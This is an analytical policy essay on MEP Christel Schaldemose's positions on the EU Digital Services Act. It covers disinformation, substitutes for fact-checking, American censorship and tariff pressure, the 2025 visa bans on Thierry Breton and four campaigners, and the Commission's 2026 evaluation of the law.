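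Labels address only half of her worry. They warn viewers about fakes the platform has caught, but they help little when a politician disowns a genuine video. As long as some fakes go undetected, a missing label doesn't prove that a video is real. Viewers also need evidence of where the genuine recording came from.

Schaldemose said she was also working on these questions through Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield. Parliament set it up in December 2024 to assess policies that protect the fairness and integrity of elections, with a focus on interference through very large platforms (European Parliament, 2025). She listed media freedom, media literacy and resilient electoral processes among the committee's subjects. None of these is mainly a duty of platforms, so she evidently does not expect the DSA alone to protect elections.

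### Who decides what is "real disinformation"?

Schaldemose has responded to the objection that politicians could use the word "disinformation" to get rid of their opponents. She said that she meant "real disinformation that is dangerous", that it was "not up to me to judge", and that this was why the arm's-length principle existed.

This leaves the judgement to the companies, which have the data but also have their own interests, and X has an owner who campaigns. The Commission still plays some part in the judgement, because it can't decide whether a remedy against disinformation is effective without some idea of how much there is, and somebody has to decide what to count.

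She was not quite consistent about the remedy either. She said platforms need not remove content unless it is illegal, but later in the same interview asked them to make an effort "to get rid of posts" that are real disinformation or foreign interference. The DSA supports the first statement. It requires platforms to reduce the risk from lawful falsehoods, for example by showing them to fewer people, but doesn't require platforms to delete them.

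The best answer in the law is to look at behaviour before truth. National law and the courts decide what is illegal. For the rest, Article 34 requires platforms to examine how manipulation of their service, including through fake accounts and automation, affects the risks. An investigator can establish that 27,000 accounts belong to one network, or that somebody secretly paid an influencer, without deciding whether the candidate's claims were true. The Romanian case takes this approach. Users' right to reasons and an appeal gives them some protection when a company judges badly.

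This works for most foreign interference, but not when a sincere person's false claim about vaccines spreads because millions of other sincere people like it. Rules about fake accounts won't help then, because nobody has manipulated anything. The company does have to judge whether such a claim is true, or rely on fact-checkers or volunteers to do so, and the Commission can only ask whether the company took the risk seriously and tested what its feed was doing.

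### Showing that a substitute works as well

Schaldemose says a substitute for fact-checking must have the same kind of impact, but Article 35 does not require this. Under that article, a measure must address the risk, not match whatever it replaces, so a company could comply with a weaker measure than the one it dropped, or fall short with a stronger one. The Commission came close to her standard for elections in 2024, when it published its first election guidelines and said that platforms that do not follow them must prove their own measures are equally effective. The guidelines are recommendations, so the Commission would still have to establish a breach that stands up in court.

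Proving equal effect would take more than counting labels. If a false claim is on course for a million views, a label that arrives after 20% of them and cuts the rest by 30% prevents 240,000 views. A label that arrives after 90% and cuts the rest by half is more persuasive but prevents only 50,000. Community notes have to wait for agreement, so the delay could matter more than the quality of the notes.

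A platform could measure this by showing notes to some users and fact-checks to others, then comparing what spreads. Outsiders cannot run that experiment, so they have to rely on cruder evidence. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), a review by the think tank CFG, describes a study by a NATO research centre that used AI to classify Facebook posts from Polish and Lithuanian accounts in 2023 and 2024. The study found no overall fall in harmful content after the DSA took effect. That is discouraging but not decisive, since there might have been more harmful content without the law, and Schaldemose's principle is about how far posts spread, not how many there are. CFG also reports that, before the disinformation code became part of the DSA, Meta lagged behind Google and TikTok in measuring the impact of its actions.

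According to Albert, KPMG, which audited TikTok's 2024 risk assessment, said it could not form an opinion on the company's risk management without the criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings. The audit therefore depended on the Commission, which itself relies partly on audits to judge platforms.

The draft guidelines of November 2026 would help with some of this. Before every national election, platforms would test their algorithms for manipulation. They would also record changes to their recommendation systems in the six months before the vote, and report within 30 days of it on how they reduced the risks. This would give the Commission something to compare and move part of the work to before the vote, as Barna wanted. Independent researchers would still need the platforms' data to check the reports, and the Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok over that access are still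 open.

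## Her answer to American pressure and the law's credibility

Schaldemose defends the platforms' duty to reduce the risks of lawful posts, and the American government attacks it. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance suggested that Europe was backtracking on freedom of expression and spoke of "digital censorship". In a memorandum the same month, the White House threatened tariffs against countries that fine American companies. An interviewer at CSIS asked Schaldemose about both on 26 February, and her replies are her fullest known defence of the law since it took effect.

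### The American case

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee have made the censorship argument. Propp (2026), in *The Trump Administration Targets Europe’s Content Moderation Laws*, quotes a staff report complaining that European regulators label political speech and humour "disinformation" or "hate speech" and then make platforms change their rules worldwide. Many companies do write European requirements into their global terms of service, because a single set of rules is simpler to run, and posts by Americans can then be removed in America too. But Propp describes this as the companies' choice, made for simplicity and caution, whereas the staff report says that regulators "require" it. Schaldemose told CSIS that "we are not regulating the United States", which is legally correct but doesn't address this side effect.

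The Americans' best evidence is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, wrote to Musk during the 2024 presidential campaign about an online interview with Trump. He warned that "spillovers" of American speech into the EU could lead the Commission to act against X. Breton resigned soon afterwards, reportedly under pressure from the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The later fine on X was unrelated to the interview, but a company that gets such a letter from its regulator could reasonably take it as a threat over political speech.

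Washington also objects on trade grounds. In August 2025, days after the EU and the United States published the details of a trade deal, Trump promised "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that kept "discriminatory" digital taxes and rules. Scott (2025) notes in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* that politicians from both American parties call the EU's digital rules trade barriers. The Commission replied that these rules had never been part of the trade talks. In November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged EU ministers to "reconsider" the DSA and the Digital Markets Act in return for lower metal tariffs, an offer that Commissioner Teresa Ribera called "blackmail", according to TechSpot.

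On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the X fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred Breton and four campaigners from the United States. Bahgat (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*, identifies the four:

- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which advises advertisers
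- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Rubio accused them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms". The leaders of Parliament's political groups called the ban on Breton a "dangerous precedent", according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament blasts US over visa ban on former Commissioner Breton*. Propp points out that the administration could have gone further, since it did not target serving officials or freeze anyone's assets.

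The threats continued in July 2026, when American lawmakers urged Trump to open an investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act under Section 301, a provision of American trade law that can lead to tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million, and there were new calls for Trump to retaliate (Jacobsen, 2026, *Trump har truet med straftold før*).

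Some of the criticism comes from inside Europe. Nicola Procaccini of the conservative ECR group called the demands for stricter enforcement "an excessive reaction to the left’s declining dominance" of debate on social media, as Kroet reported in January 2025. The Romanian case gives his claim some support, because it concerns a nationalist's campaign. The other cases are about counterfeit goods, scam advertisements and teenagers' feeds, and it is hard to see what the left gains from them.

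### Her replies in Washington

Schaldemose's main reply to the charge of censorship was that the DSA "is not about the content", because member states decide what is illegal. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not, she said, in Denmark. X would have to remove such a post in Germany once someone reported it, while Danes "might go into a debate" with the author. The regulation largely supports her. Article 3(h) defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, and Propp notes that national law settles most questions about speech. But her statement that the EU "is not saying what is illegal" is too broad, because EU law also helps determine what is illegal. A 2008 framework decision, for instance, obliges member states, including Denmark, to punish Holocaust denial that is likely to incite violence or hatred.

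This reply also leaves out the systemic-risk duties, which the Americans dislike most. These duties extend to lawful content, and under the DSA's preamble platforms should "pay particular attention" to misleading content such as disinformation. They are therefore partly about content, even if a platform can fulfil them without deleting anything. Schaldemose's arm's-length principle is a better answer, because under it officials do not rule on individual posts.

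She also said that the law covers Chinese, European and Middle Eastern companies and doesn't exist to keep American ones out. Peers finds that nearly half of the companies with designated services are non-American, among them Temu, Shein, Booking.com and Zalando, though he names none from the Middle East. The fines are stronger evidence, because the Chinese company AliExpress had to pay far more than X. The threshold of 45 million users falls heavily on the country with the most large platforms, as any law about very large platforms would, but Chinese competitors have to meet the same obligations.

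Schaldemose argued that if Europeans feel their freedom of speech is under pressure, the cause may be the platforms' own "community standards", which often allow less than the law does. People then blame the EU for removals that the companies chose to make. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. So platforms do restrict a lot of material without good reason, and the right to appeal restores some of it. But the figures don't separate removals under a company's own standards from those made out of fear of European law. If companies write the law into their terms of service, even the moderators may not know which reason applied.

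Critics answer that the threat of fines can make platforms remove lawful speech. Suppose a moderator thinks a reported post is probably lawful but isn't sure. If the post stays up, the company may become liable for it, and many such mistakes could lead to a fine. If the moderator deletes it, the company loses almost nothing. Propp cites some evidence that Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, the model for the DSA's procedure on reported content, led platforms to follow the principle "if in doubt, delete" and remove more than the law required.

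The DSA makes a wrongful deletion a little more expensive for the company, which has to give reasons and handle any appeal, but many users won't bother to complain. There is no known estimate of how much lawful speech companies have removed because of the DSA. Schaldemose's claim that the companies' own standards are to blame is therefore plausible but unproven.

Schaldemose, who trained as a historian, also said that it had never been so easy for so many people to reach such a large audience. She was more worried about people who stay out of online debates because of the tone, as Danish surveys show many women do. That concern is a good reason to care about what platforms amplify, but it doesn't help somebody whose lawful post a platform has deleted.

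At the end of the interview she added that American companies "all welcomed" the DSA when she negotiated it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, says American technology firms spent millions of euros on lobbying while the EU drafted the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. Both accounts may be true, since a company can welcome a law in a meeting and also pay lobbyists to weaken it. The companies' approval is little evidence of how the law affects their users' free speech.

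### From dialogue to standing firm

Schaldemose took a conciliatory tone in Washington in February 2025. She and six other members of IMCO met Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, according to Stieffatre in *Several MEPs in Washington to defend European regulation*. She told CSIS that she wanted a dialogue "without shouting at each other, without threatening each other". She said there was "no doubt" that the EU would answer American tariffs with its own, but she found this "stupid and unreasonable" because consumers would pay.

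That summer the EU instead accepted a deal with a 15% American tariff on most of its goods. Scott's trade figures help explain why retaliation was unattractive. In 2024 the United States bought $235.9 billion more in goods from the EU than it sold there, but had a surplus of $88.6 billion in services. So Europe has more sales to lose in a tariff war over goods. It has more leverage over services, including digital ones, but Schaldemose spoke only of tariffs on American products.

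In February 2026 she returned to the United States with Parliament's Democracy Shield committee. The delegation met Justice Department and FBI officials and discussed EU digital law with senior House Judiciary staff, according to the European Parliament's *Reinforcing transatlantic cooperation and addressing common digital challenges* (2026). A few days later, on 25 February, IMCO held a hearing with Breton and three of the four banned campaigners.

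At the hearing, Schaldemose said that American officials seemed unfamiliar with what the DSA does and asked whether Europe needed to explain it better. Breton disagreed. He said that he had spent years explaining the law in person to officials and chief executives, and that they understood it and had made a deliberate political choice (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Parliament Committee Confronts US Visa Bans Over DSA, Urges Commission Action*).

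Breton is probably right about the people leading the campaign. The House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed thousands of pages of platforms' internal emails, so its staff almost certainly knew the subject. An FBI official who works on hacking might well not know it, and it is unclear which officials Schaldemose meant. She had not ruled out Breton's explanation herself. A year earlier she told CSIS that she didn't know whether Vance's charge was a misunderstanding or "a deliberate way of, you know, talking down to Europeans".

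But Breton's own summary of the law is a good reason to explain it better. He told members that the DSA applies Europe's offline speech rules online, "not more, not less". That describes the rules on illegal content but leaves out the duties on systemic risk. No offline law makes a newspaper measure its effect on teenagers' mental health every year. An American who reads the regulation after hearing this summary will find duties Breton didn't mention and may conclude that Europeans are hiding something.

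A better explanation could still matter to people who haven't made up their minds. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Brando Benifei, who chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, said Europe was ready to relaunch dialogue with the new Congress (European Parliament (2026)). Europe may find more sympathy in Congress on speech than on trade, because Democrats have also complained about the trade effects.

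Schaldemose sounded firmer at the hearing than she had in 2025. The more the Americans pushed, she said, "the more we probably will stand up for it". Two days earlier she had been milder on trade. Trump had just announced new tariffs after the US Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones, and Parliament's trade committee postponed its vote on the deal with the United States. Schaldemose thought it "fair enough" to pause but wanted Parliament to approve the deal eventually, according to doi.dk's *EU Parliament postpones approval of trade deal with US* (2026). Parliament gave the tariff legislation final approval on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament's *EU-US trade* (2026)). Her two positions are consistent if Europe treats tariffs as negotiable and the DSA as a matter of its own law, which is the Commission's official position.

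### Did American pressure slow the cases?

French President Emmanuel Macron doubted that the Commission was keeping to that line. In November 2025, about a week before the Commission fined X, he said that some DSA cases had been with the Commission for about two years and that this was far too long. He blamed officials in the Commission and in national capitals who were afraid of an "American offensive". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission "is fully behind" its digital laws. He said that some investigations were broader than others and that each had to hold up in court.

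The timing of the cases gives Macron's theory only weak support. Schaldemose called the Commission "too slow" the day after Trump returned to office, so the earlier delays need another explanation. The cases against Chinese companies have not gone faster either. The Commission took longer to fine AliExpress than X, and its investigation of TikTok and the Romanian election is still open. Legal caution and a lack of staff explain this pattern better than fear of Washington does. The comparison with X is rough, though, because the breaches in that decision were simpler to prove.

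American pressure could have delayed the X decision or reduced the fine. Scott wrote in August 2025 that the decision might come as soon as September, but it came in December, and the fine was lower than many observers had expected. But the threats have not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies. It opened the Grok investigation a month after the visa bans and has since issued new findings against Meta. Matthias Kettemann, a media-law scholar, called the X fine "a turning point" that proved the DSA to be more than "a set of symbolic rules" (Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*).

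The pressure may do more damage outside the Commission. HateAid is a *trusted flagger*, which means platforms must handle its reports of illegal content first, and von Hodenberg told IMCO that this role was the reason for the ban. Ballon said that the House Judiciary Committee published emails with the names of campaigners and Commission staff visible but those of platform employees hidden. In the second half of 2025, Jordan sent letters to at least three organisations active in both the EU and the United States, threatening to force them to hand over internal documents. The Commission can withstand a hostile letter, but a small research group may decide to study something else, and the DSA relies on such groups to find what the platforms' own assessments miss.

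### The evaluation and simpler rules

In January 2026 the Commission told members of Parliament that the DSA had had a "significant impact" but that compliance was still unsatisfactory (Tar, 2026, *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises*). On 4 December 2026 it opened the law's full evaluation, due by November 2027. Anyone can submit evidence until 22 January 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists the subjects for feedback, including the range of services covered, the overlap with other laws, the handling of reported content, complaints, out-of-court settlement and codes of conduct. Several of these bear on the censorship dispute. The Commission could find out how often platforms wrongly remove lawful posts after a report, and whether users who win an appeal get their posts back soon enough for it to matter. That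 evidence would help Schaldemose's case more than another assurance that the DSA isn't about content. The announcement doesn't mention the length of investigations, but critics could propose deadlines in their submissions.

Any change to the law after the evaluation would still require the usual negotiation between Parliament and the Council. Schaldemose says a fast negotiation takes a year, so new rules could hardly apply before late 2028. She has made no known comment on the evaluation, which opened only recently.

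Schaldemose told CSIS in 2025 that "one or two or three rules" could probably be simplified, that the EU has "a tendency to make big laws", and that it could learn from the United States about making business easier. But she didn't name a rule she would cut, and she called the DSA "not a very complicated law". Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, went further that July, telling Euronews (2025) that there were "no sacred cows" and that the review should cover all the EU's digital rules, including the DSA.

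The Commission's simplification package of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, mainly concerned matters other than the Digital Services Act. The consultation before it covered data, cookies, cybersecurity reports, the AI Act and electronic identity (European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Breton nevertheless believed Washington was behind attempts to dismantle the EU's digital laws and warned Europeans not to be "useful idiots", as quoted in European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*.

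Breton's warning makes Schaldemose's openness to simplification harder to act on. If the EU relaxes a rule while the United States is threatening tariffs, companies may conclude that threats work, even if the rule was bad. But if the EU keeps a bad rule to avoid giving that impression, Washington is still influencing European law. The Commission can reduce the problem by publishing its evidence before proposing any change and applying the change equally to American, Chinese and European companies. It could then easily defend removing a duplicate report, but would find it much harder to defend weakening duties on systemic risk while the main cases against Meta and X are still open.
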